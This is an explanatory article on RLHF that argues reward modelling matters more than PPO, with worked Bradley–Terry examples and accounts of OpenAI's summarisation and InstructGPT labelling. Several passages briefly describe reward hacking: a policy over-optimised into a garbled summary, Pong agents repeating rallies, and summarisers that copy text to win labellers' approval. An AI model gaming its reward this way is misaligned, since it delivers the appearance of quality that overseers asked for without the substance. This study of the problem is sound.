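# The role of reward modelling in RLHF, and why PPO is secondary to it in practice

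## The two halves of RLHF and the question of which one matters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, once those models have learned to predict text. The method has two halves. In the first, people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer. In the second, an optimiser uses the reward model's scores to change the language model so that its responses score higher. The classic optimiser is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017.

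Arguably, the reward model determines most of the result in RLHF, and PPO is one replaceable way of using it. This is despite the fact that reinforcement learning gave the method its name and takes a lot of compute. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of a 2020 project, reports that this step took about 320 GPU-days for a model of 6.7 billion parameters. Which half matters more affects whether a developer should spend money on better comparisons or better algorithms, and where to look for the cause when a trained model behaves badly.

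RLHF is now one of several stages that developers put a model through after its initial training. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Checkable problems don't require a model of human preferences, so the question of which half of RLHF matters applies to the stage where quality is a matter of preference.

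### One prompt through the pipeline

OpenAI's 2020 project trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one of them, a 28-year-old man from San Jose who surfs and snowboards asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. That post can serve as the prompt.

After its initial training, a language model summarises poorly because it has only learned to continue text. Given a question, it may continue with more similar questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this by training the model on examples of the task done properly, in this case Reddit posts paired with the short summaries their authors wrote, to produce the SFT model.

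Imitation has limits, though. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the research paper from the same project, points out that this kind of training does not separate important errors from trivial ones. An invented fact and a slightly different synonym both count as departures from the example. The model learns from bad examples as well as good ones. Good examples are also hard to write. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

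A labeller then reads the gymnastics post and compares two candidate summaries. The first is a question about whether 28 is too late to start. The second is much the same question but includes the details that the man would be a beginner and lives in San Jose. The labeller picks one, and the prompt, the two responses and the choice make up a preference pair. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

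The reward model is trained on these pairs. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, but its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, is replaced with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the network until the preferred response in a pair tends to get the higher number. The usual rule for this, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one response. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would change nothing, so OpenAI shifted the scores to give the human-written summaries an average of zero. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of summaries without anyone reading them.

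Optimisation comes next, and its vocabulary is borrowed from reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In RLHF, the policy is the language model itself, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. The reward is a number that measures how well the action turned out. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by scoring its attempts. The policy writes a summary of the gymnastics post, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the policy's choices more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. OpenAI repeated this for a million summaries. Unlike in supervised training, nobody supplies a correct answer.

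If training maximises the score alone, the policy can drift into text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting policy, called the reference model, and reduce the reward as the policy moves away from it. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model would rarely produce. The amount subtracted from the reward is called the KL penalty, and a weight, β, sets its size.

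Stiennon and colleagues use the KL penalty to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model has seen, and to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing. They also trained policies with different penalty weights to see how far the reward model's scores could be trusted. A policy optimised too hard against the reward model summarised the gymnastics post with a line that begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in swearing.

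The penalty is part of the target, though it is easy to attribute to PPO. Liu and colleagues describe the reward minus the penalty as the target, and PPO as a practical way to approximately reach it. A different algorithm could optimize the same target.

### From game clips to InstructGPT

The approach took its modern form outside language modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained software agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without access to the game score or any other built-in reward. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from their choices while the agent trained on the rewards it predicted. With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents that had the true reward. With 900, collected in under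 an hour, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function.

These experiments did not use PPO. The team used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for the Atari games and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots, and wrote that any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the domain would work. However, the experiments are limited evidence that these algorithms are interchangeable. TRPO is PPO's direct predecessor, and the team deliberately used only policy gradient methods because they cope better with a reward that changes during training.

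The same paper describes an early failure. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and agents that maximised it behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they repeated the same rally endlessly.

Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues (2019) introduced PPO in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and added a KL penalty. For continuing a story in a given style, 5,000 comparisons were enough, and people preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's 86% of the time. For summaries, the team used 60,000 comparisons, but the resulting models were what they called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the preamble.

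The hired labellers preferred the copied summaries even to the human-written ones. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers seem to have used copying as a quick check that a summary was accurate. When choosing among four summaries, labellers agreed with researchers only 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time. PPO had raised the score it was given, but the labels behind that score rewarded copying.

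Stiennon and colleagues set out to improve the labels. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors on hourly pay, trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and tracked how often they agreed with the researchers. Agreement rose to 77% on two-way comparisons, though the older figure is for a choice among four, so the two are not directly comparable. The team also moved to larger models, collected comparisons in large batches, and used a separate network for PPO's value function, which estimates the reward still to come. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only supervised training.

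The recipe became widely known through InstructGPT, which extended it from summaries to general requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for PPO. About 40 contractors did the labelling. Labellers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, saying it had been trained by the same methods with slight differences in data collection.

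### Two ideas joined by a score

These results showed that the whole pipeline worked, but not which part of it was responsible. A pseudonymous reader of the summarisation paper, nostalgebraist, raised this almost at once in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, arguing that OpenAI had combined two almost unrelated ideas.

The first half of RLHF collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them. This is supervised learning on an awkward kind of data, and it succeeds if the model predicts the labels well. The second half tunes a language model so that its whole responses maximise some score. Ordinary language-model training needs a target for every word, whereas reinforcement learning can use the single number that the reward model gives for an entire response. PPO would run in the same way if that number came from a spelling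 checker or a measure of sentiment. On this view, the reward model is the only link between the halves, and good final results could come from an excellent reward model, from the use of reinforcement learning, or from both. OpenAI's paper did not separate the two effects.

nostalgebraist was sceptical that reinforcement learning was needed at all. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had reached striking quality through next-word training alone, and many of the errors people object to sit in particular words. If a model writes that Paris is the capital of Canada, a labeller could simply mark the word "Canada". This works less well for faults such as poor coverage or a bad choice of emphasis, which belong to a summary as a whole.

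nostalgebraist also drew on a failed attempt by Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, to use OpenAI's released code. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* reports that about 7,400 ratings and 23 rounds of training produced music that won only 93 of 210 blind comparisons. nostalgebraist took this as a sign that the reinforcement learning half was unstable. Gwern mainly suspected a shortage of ratings, and the reward model was easy to fool, though poor settings may have contributed. The optimiser depends completely on the score, as one of the code's rules showed. It gave a fixed score of −1 to any sample without a full stop near the start, which was meant for English prose. Music notation rarely contains full stops, so every sample scored −1 and training could not begin until Gwern removed the rule.

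Commenters also discussed why a fixed reward model had failed in 2017 but worked in 2020. One suggested the KL penalty, which the 2017 experiments lacked. Another replied that the 2019 work already had the penalty, so the improvement since then had to come from something else, such as more or better labels or bigger models. The first commenter agreed that label quality and model size were the likely reasons.

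That explanation fits OpenAI's emphasis on labelling, and it at least partly favours the reward side, though bigger models improve the policy as well as the reward model. But it was a guess, and OpenAI changed the labels, the model size, the collection schedule and a piece of PPO all at once between 2019 and 2020. The PPO change mattered too, because updates to the value function could damage the policy early in training when the two shared parameters. OpenAI also acknowledges that, because of the cost, it never tested plain supervised training on high-quality demonstrations collected with the same budget.

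The two halves of RLHF are not cleanly separable, because how good a reward model is depends partly on which responses the optimiser trains the policy to produce. A reward model that is accurate on the SFT model's summaries may be unreliable on those of a heavily trained policy. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in summarisation even with a KL penalty. In 71% of comparisons, people preferred the policy whose reward model received fresh labels during training over one whose reward model had seen only the original model's output. In the style tasks, fresh labels made no difference.

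### Three claims inside one

Even if PPO is secondary, RLHF needs some form of optimisation to turn the reward model's scores into better responses. The claim that PPO is secondary can be divided into three statements that experiments can test, and some could be true while others are false.

1. **Other optimisers do about as well with the same reward model.** A fair test keeps the reward model, the starting policy and the permitted distance from the reference model fixed, and replaces only PPO. The replacement might be a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, or just generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest score. A consistent lead for PPO, judged by people and not by the reward model's own scores, would count against the claim.

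2. **Changing the preference data or the reward model changes the result more than changing the optimiser.** This requires experiments that vary both sides, and "more" depends on how widely each side varies. A reward model trained on random labels will make any algorithm look unimportant, and a badly tuned PPO will make the algorithm look decisive. The useful comparison is between options that a competent team would actually consider. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, complicates the comparison because it changes both sides at once.

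3. **The characteristic failures come from the reward.** If they do, outputs like the garbled gymnastics summary should appear under any optimiser that pushes the score hard enough, and better rewards should reduce them. If they come from PPO, they should largely disappear when another algorithm reaches the same score.

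## From pairwise labels to a score

### Why people compare instead of grading

Asking labellers to compare two responses avoids most of the inconsistency that comes from asking them for scores. If a developer asked for a mark from 1 to 5 on one summary of the gymnastics post, one labeller's 4 might be another's 3, and a labeller might become stricter over a long session. In a comparison, someone who marks harshly is harsh on both responses. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, note that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores.

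Lambert reports that developers usually train on relative judgements and treat ratings as extra information. The two formats can look alike on a labeller's screen. Anthropic's early chatbot work used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other, but training used only which response the labeller preferred. Developers working with UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated judgements, start with ratings and turn them into pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one.

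A pairwise label shows which response is better, but not by how much or whether either is any good. The label can be valid even when both responses are factually wrong.

### The model and its loss

The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, assumes that every response has a score r, and that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a 50% chance that people prefer A, and the chance approaches 100% as A's score rises above B's. An older form of the same rule gives each response a positive strength, e^r, and makes its chance of being preferred proportional to that strength. If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, people prefer A four times out of five.

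One way to justify the formula is to assume that a labeller perceives each response's score with a random error and picks whichever seems better. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, show that the logistic formula follows exactly if the errors are independent and have a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, instead assume that each labeller is consistent but biased, and that the randomness comes from which labeller gets the pair. Disagreement between people then counts as noise, an assumption that causes problems later.

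Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Write r_w for the score of the response that won a comparison and r_l for the score of the one that lost. The model gives that label the probability σ(r_w − r_l). If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns a quantity to maximise into one to minimise. Each preference pair then contributes

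loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

This is the standard loss for reward models, and DPO uses it too, with a different formula for the score. It is the same loss as in logistic regression, the usual method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Liu and colleagues show this for the case where the score is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response. The difference between two scores is then the same weighted sum of the feature differences, so fitting the reward model is logistic regression with those differences as inputs. A neural network replaces the fixed features with learned ones, but the loss stays the same.

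### A worked example

Suppose labellers compare three summaries of the gymnastics post, A, B and C. A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 7 of 10. If p is the model's probability that A beats B, the first result has likelihood p⁸(1 − p)², which is highest at p = 0.8. The score gap that gives this probability is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The gap between B and C is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

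Nobody has compared A with C, but the gaps add up to 2.23, so the model predicts that A beats C about 90% of the time. The method is attractive mainly because it places scattered judgements on one scale and predicts the outcome of comparisons that nobody made. The exact curve matters little here. The psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses normal errors instead of Gumbel ones, predicts 91% from the same data.

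Now suppose ten people do compare A with C, and only six prefer A. No set of scores can reproduce all three results exactly, so maximum likelihood gives the scores that make the results most probable. With C fixed at 0, B gets 0.28 and A gets 0.99.

| Comparison | Share who preferred the first | Prediction after fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | 67% |
| B against C | 70% | 57% |
| A against C | 60% | 73% |

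The fitted scores still rank the responses A, B, C, but A's lead over C has more than halved, and every prediction is off by 13 percentage points. The scores exactly reproduce the total number of comparisons each response won (14 for A, 9 for B and 7 for C), but not how often it beat each of the others.

Real preference data is much sparser than this, with each response typically appearing in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, which had collected 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. A single label alone would push the gap between the two scores towards infinity, because the label becomes more probable as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. Using one network to produce all the scores prevents this, because an adjustment for one pair also changes the scores of thousands of similar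 responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth true reward, a network trained this way recovers the true reward up to an added constant.

### How strongly each pair pulls

Training adjusts the network in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a single pair, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(r_w − r_l) as the score gap r_w − r_l widens. This rate scales the pair's effect on the update, and it equals the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being preferred.

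| Gap (winner minus loser) | Predicted chance of the label | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair that the model already ranks confidently and correctly has little effect, so training concentrates on pairs it is unsure about or ranks wrongly. This is efficient when the labels are right, but it also gives labelling mistakes more weight. If the model scores one response 4 points higher than the other and a careless labeller picks the lower-scored one, the wrong label produces a gradient about 55 times as large as the correct label would.

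Random mistakes mostly shrink the scores. If labellers flip 10% of their answers by accident, A's 80% win rate over B becomes 74%, and the gap between their scores falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but the order is unchanged. Systematic mistakes are worse, because the reward model is trained to fit them as if they were preferences. The labellers who favoured copied summaries in OpenAI's 2019 project made this kind of mistake.

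Sun and colleagues calculate how the share of correct labels depends on how well labellers can tell good responses from bad and how much the responses differ in quality. At one baseline setting, labellers get about 67% of pairs right. Raising the variance in quality tenfold, with the same labellers, increases this to 84%. A developer can therefore improve the labels by choosing responses that vary more in quality, without hiring better labellers.

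### Ties and strength of preference

The Bradley–Terry model gives ties a probability of zero, though people often can't choose between two responses. Some developers avoid ties by using a scale with no midpoint. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes another simple approach, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Training on a tie then pulls the two scores together. When the scores differ by 2, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.38.

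Two older models treat a tie as a third outcome. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model adds a threshold, η, that a response has to clear to win. The chance that A wins becomes σ(r(A) − r(B) − η), the chance that B wins has the same form with the scores swapped, and the remainder is the chance of a tie. With η = 0.5, the chance of a tie is 24% when the scores are equal and 11% when they are 2 apart.

Davidson's 1970 model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two strengths. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that this keeps the odds of A winning against B winning the same as in Bradley–Terry, whereas Rao and Kupper's threshold changes them. There is little human data for choosing between the two models. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports gains from modelling ties, but lists as a limitation the lack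 of human-labelled datasets with ties, which are expensive to collect.

Strength of preference can also enter the loss. For Llama 2, a language model from 2023, Meta subtracted a margin, m, from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l − m).

In Lambert's example, the preferred response is rated 5 and the other 2, so the margin is 3. If the reward model already scores the preferred response 2 points higher, the ordinary loss has a gradient of only 0.12. The margin raises it to 0.73, so training keeps widening the gap. This restores some of the information lost in pairwise comparison, but it also brings back the rating scale's problems. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale, and Lambert says no variant of the loss has become standard practice.

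### What the labels can't determine

Labellers normally compare responses to the same prompt, so the data only constrains score differences within a prompt. Adding 5 to every score for the gymnastics post and subtracting 3 from every score for another post would leave the loss unchanged. Zeng and colleagues note that the best-fitting reward is unique only once someone fixes the score of a reference response. A trained network will still produce scores for both posts, but the difference between their average scores comes from its starting weights and how it generalises, and the labels can't be used to check that difference.

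Pairwise labels only compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores fits the labels equally well. For most purposes this ambiguity is harmless. Best-of-N, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score, only compares responses to one prompt. Adding the constant also doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty. The ambiguity would matter to a developer who kept every response scoring above 2, whatever the prompt, because the cut-off would be strict for some prompts and lenient for others.

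Comparing responses to different prompts would put their scores on a common scale. Sun and colleagues found that this produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, on two datasets and with six language models. The benefit was greatest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality and so are easier to label correctly. However, another reward model supplied the labels in these experiments, and people may find it harder to judge whether a good poem is better than a mediocre answer to a tax question.

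The unit of the score is also a convention. A gap of 1.39 means people choose the higher-scoring response 80% of the time. That gap could reflect a small difference in quality that most people notice or a large one that people often miss. More consistent labellers would produce bigger gaps between the same responses.

### Preferences that go round in circles

A single score can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A scores above B and B above C, then A has to score above C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that cycles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. For example, people might prefer summary A to B for its accuracy, C to A for its style, and B to C for some other quality.

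Suppose that in the worked example only four people in ten prefer A to C, instead of six, so that the preferences form a cycle. A now has 12 wins, and B and C have 9 each. The best fit puts A 0.41 above both of the others and predicts that 60% of people prefer A to C, when 60% actually prefer C. If every preference in the cycle were 7 out of 10, the three scores would be equal, and the optimiser would learn nothing from the 30 judgements despite the fairly decisive majorities.

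It is less clear how often this happens. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats cycles mainly as judging errors and reports that filtering them out of AI-generated feedback works well in practice. It acknowledges that the filter would discard valid preferences if responses excel in different ways. By contrast, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests whether random error can explain the inconsistent choices of language models. If it could, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The 80%, 70% and 60% in the table above fail this test without forming a cycle. Every combination of model and dataset also failed it after controls for the order and labelling of the options. This matters where developers use language models as labellers, but it is weak evidence about people,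 and a statistically significant violation may still be small.

Several alternatives drop the single score:

- **Vector scores.** The General Preference Model, which *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes, gives each response a list of numbers and calculates a preference from two lists at once. This allows cycles.
- **Nash learning from human feedback.** A network takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Training then looks for a policy that holds up against any rival policy, as in a two-player game.
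- **A Markov chain.** Koriyama and Liang start from one response and repeatedly move to another, favouring those that people prefer to the current one. The policy is the distribution that this process settles into.

Koriyama and Liang also prove that when preferences have no cyclic part, Nash learning and the Markov chain give the same policy as ordinary RLHF, and that when the cyclic part is small, both add nearly the same small correction to that policy. The case for replacing the reward model therefore depends on finding large cycles in human labels, and the evidence so far doesn't establish that they are common.

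### Pooling people who disagree

Disagreement between labellers is a more serious problem because it can arise without cycles or mistakes. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that fitting one set of scores to everyone's labels ranks responses by Borda count, meaning by their average chance of beating the others. This happens because, as the worked example showed, the fit matches each response's total wins, so the response with the most wins gets the highest score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and scores that can take any value.

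Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme, while richer students would slightly prefer other information. Suppose that 80% of users are well off, and that mentioning the grant lowers the benefit to each of them by 1 unit and raises it by 20 for each of the others. Mentioning it then raises the average benefit by 3.2 units per user. But 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the reward model scores mentioning it 1.39 lower, and a perfect optimiser will train the chatbot not to mention it.

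The scores do follow average benefit in some cases, such as when the differences between people affect every response in the same way. In general, though, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because the labels don't record how much each person cares. Ratings could record this, which is a real advantage over comparisons, but they warn that ratings might also give too much influence to people with extreme views. With the Borda count, labellers can gain by misreporting their preferences. For example, someone who wants A to win can vote against its closest rival even when they think the rival is better than the response it's compared with.

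An experiment on real data suggests that the effect matters. Anthropic published a dataset in which some labellers chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on both together, and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, and the combined model did so 25% of the time. The experiment didn't use PPO or any other optimiser to train a chatbot on these scores, so the fault was in the scores themselves.

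Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, which widens where labellers disagree. Ranking responses by the low end of that range cut the combined model's rate from 25% to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The range doesn't show who disagrees with whom. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that identifying the groups behind the data requires rankings of at least three responses, which pairwise labels don't provide.

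Limits on the reward model create a further difficulty. If scores can take any value, a response that everyone prefers to another always gets the higher score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge et al., 2024) shows that this guarantee can fail when the score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the result to more flexible formulas and to small neural networks with bounded weights. Because a limited model can't fit every pair, it may misrank two nearly identical responses in order to fit pairs that differ greatly or in common ways, which dominate the loss. These are constructed cases, and they don't show that large reward models often make this mistake. In an idealised setting with linear scores, Hollender and Kraiczy restore the guarantee without changing the loss, by spreading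 the comparisons evenly over all kinds of difference.

### Whether a correct ranking is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward modelling on the grounds that the scores only need to put responses in the right order. A developer wants better responses and has no direct use for accurate preference probabilities. On this view, any transformation of the scores that preserves the order is acceptable, and the Bradley–Terry loss is one of several ways to learn a ranking.

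Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that predicts whether each response, viewed separately, won or lost its comparison, and uses its confidence in a win as the score. They compared it with Bradley–Terry models over more than 12,000 training runs, using best-of-N with 500 responses per prompt. The classifier generally did better, especially when many labels were wrong, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. Simulating the labels let them test this range of error rates, but it also guaranteed that a single true ranking existed. The defence therefore doesn't apply to the Pell Grant example, where the question is whose ranking to use.

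Whether the order of the scores is enough also depends on the optimiser. Best-of-N uses only the order, so the argument holds for the method that Sun and colleagues tested. Under a KL penalty, the spacing matters as well. In the formula that Zeng and colleagues give, the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by e^(r/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the reference model produces two responses equally often, their scores are 1.39 apart and β = 1, the ideal policy produces the better one 80% of the time. Doubling every score raises that share to 94% without changing the ranking. Doubling β undoes this, but no single value of β can correct scores that are too far apart for some pairs and too close for others.

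## Building and training the reward model

### From language model to scoring model

Developers usually build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a trained language model, as OpenAI did in its summarisation project. The trained model already handles grammar, facts and instructions.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which summarises the text up to that point. An output layer converts the hidden state into a value for every token in the vocabulary, and these values become the probabilities for the next token. In a reward model, a linear head takes the place of that layer. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

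score = w · h + b, where h is the hidden state at the last token.

The hidden state of the 6.7-billion-parameter model that Stiennon and colleagues used has 4,096 numbers, so the new head is a tiny part of the network. The head starts with random weights, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the network. The head's starting weights and the order of the data both affected the result, so the team trained each reward model with between 3 and 10 random seeds and kept the best.

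Developers read the score at the last token because a language model's hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last one reflects the whole response. They process responses in batches and add padding tokens to the shorter ones, so the example code in Lambert's RLHF Book looks for the last token that isn't padding.

Training usually takes a single pass through the data. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model quickly overfitted with more passes, meaning it memorised the training labels and got worse at predicting new ones. It was much less sensitive to the learning rate, and changes of up to 50% gave similar results.

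The last step is to normalise the scores. For InstructGPT, OpenAI added a constant so that human-written answers averaged zero, as it had for summaries. This doesn't change the gaps between scores, so they can still be read as odds. The human-written summaries that Stiennon and colleagues filtered out of their dataset scored over 0.5 lower on average than the ones they kept, which corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 against them. The labels leave a separate offset undetermined for each prompt, and one constant can't correct all of these offsets, so a score of zero matches a typical human answer only on average.

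### Why the starting model matters

Two projects show how much a reward model depends on the language model it is trained from. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained reward models from several starting models on the same roughly 80,000 preference pairs, keeping a tenth for testing. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did the same with 26 million pairs and tested the reward models on seven benchmarks. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama are families of openly available language models.

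| Starting model | Nikulkov: accuracy on held-out pairs | Skywork: average over seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 70.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 75.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 79.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 85.8 |

Larger language models generally make better reward models, but the model family matters too. Replacing Qwen3 8B with a Llama model of the same size adds 6.5 points to the Skywork average, which is most of what Qwen3 gains in going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The two experiments aren't fully independent, because the Skywork project started from Nikulkov's dataset. Still, anyone comparing two reward models should check whether they were built on the same language model before attributing a difference to the data or the loss.

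Whether the reward model starts from a pretrained or a fine-tuned model seems to matter less. Mostly for historical reasons, OpenAI built InstructGPT's reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues report similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the SFT model.

OpenAI also tried reward models with 175 billion parameters. These could predict the labels better, but their training was unstable and they made PPO require far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the 6-billion-parameter version led to equally strong policies, so OpenAI used it throughout, including to train the 175-billion-parameter policy.

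### Ranking up to nine responses at once

For InstructGPT, OpenAI sped up labelling by asking people to rank four to nine responses to a prompt at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. Labellers could mark ties, but OpenAI dropped the tied pairs before training.

Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairs, but these hold less information than 36 separate judgements. If a labeller puts the worst response at the top, that one mistake produces eight wrong labels. A ranking also can't record circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so the data never includes these preferences, which a single score can't represent.

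Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs as if each were a separate example, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. When a prompt has nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass trains the model on the same text eight times, at different points.

Their solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together and average the loss over them:

loss for one prompt = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum over pairs of log σ(r_w − r_l).

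The reward model updates once for all the response pairs from a prompt. Averaging the loss over those pairs gives a prompt with nine responses the same weight as a prompt with four. Processing the pairs together also saves computation, because nine responses need only nine passes through the model, and the resulting scores serve all 36 pairs. With this change, the model stopped overfitting, and its accuracy on new comparisons improved considerably.

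OpenAI tested whether the reward model had learned the tastes of particular people by splitting its labellers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Ranking accuracy was 72.4% for labellers who had supplied training data and 69.6% for those who hadn't, so most of what the model had learned applied to both. However, OpenAI had screened its labellers partly for agreement with its own researchers, so the fifth group was not a sample of the general public. The labellers also shared instructions, which during training told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI reversed that priority for its final evaluations, but the reward model was trained on labels made under the earlier instructions.

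### How OpenAI checked its labellers

Stiennon and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they recruited and trained labellers for their 2020 summarisation project. They recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers were paid to train, and some of their training comparisons came with immediate feedback on which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labellers stayed on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

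For each comparison, labellers first wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading it. They then recorded their choice on a nine-point confidence scale. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, which let the researchers calculate agreement rates, discuss disagreements on video calls and dismiss the weakest performers.

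The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time, slightly less often than labellers agreed with them (77%). After discussing the comparisons, the researchers agreed about 95% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest.

Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI usually collected only one label per comparison because it wanted as many different comparisons as possible. Low-confidence labels were less useful than the others but still improved the reward model, and leaving out the labellers with poorer agreement rates brought no gain.

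### The ceiling on measured accuracy

Disagreement among labellers limits a reward model's measured accuracy. If 70% of labellers prefer summary A to summary B, the best prediction is A, and it will be wrong for the other 30%.

The rate at which labellers agree shows roughly how accurate a reward model can be. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. If they all agreed on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, no model could predict more than 72.6% of their choices. If they instead split 84 to 16 on every pair, two randomly chosen labellers would agree just as often (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), but a perfect model would predict 84% of choices. For any other mixture, the maximum accuracy falls between these two figures. InstructGPT's reward model, at 72.4%, may therefore have been almost perfect or more than 11 points below the maximum.

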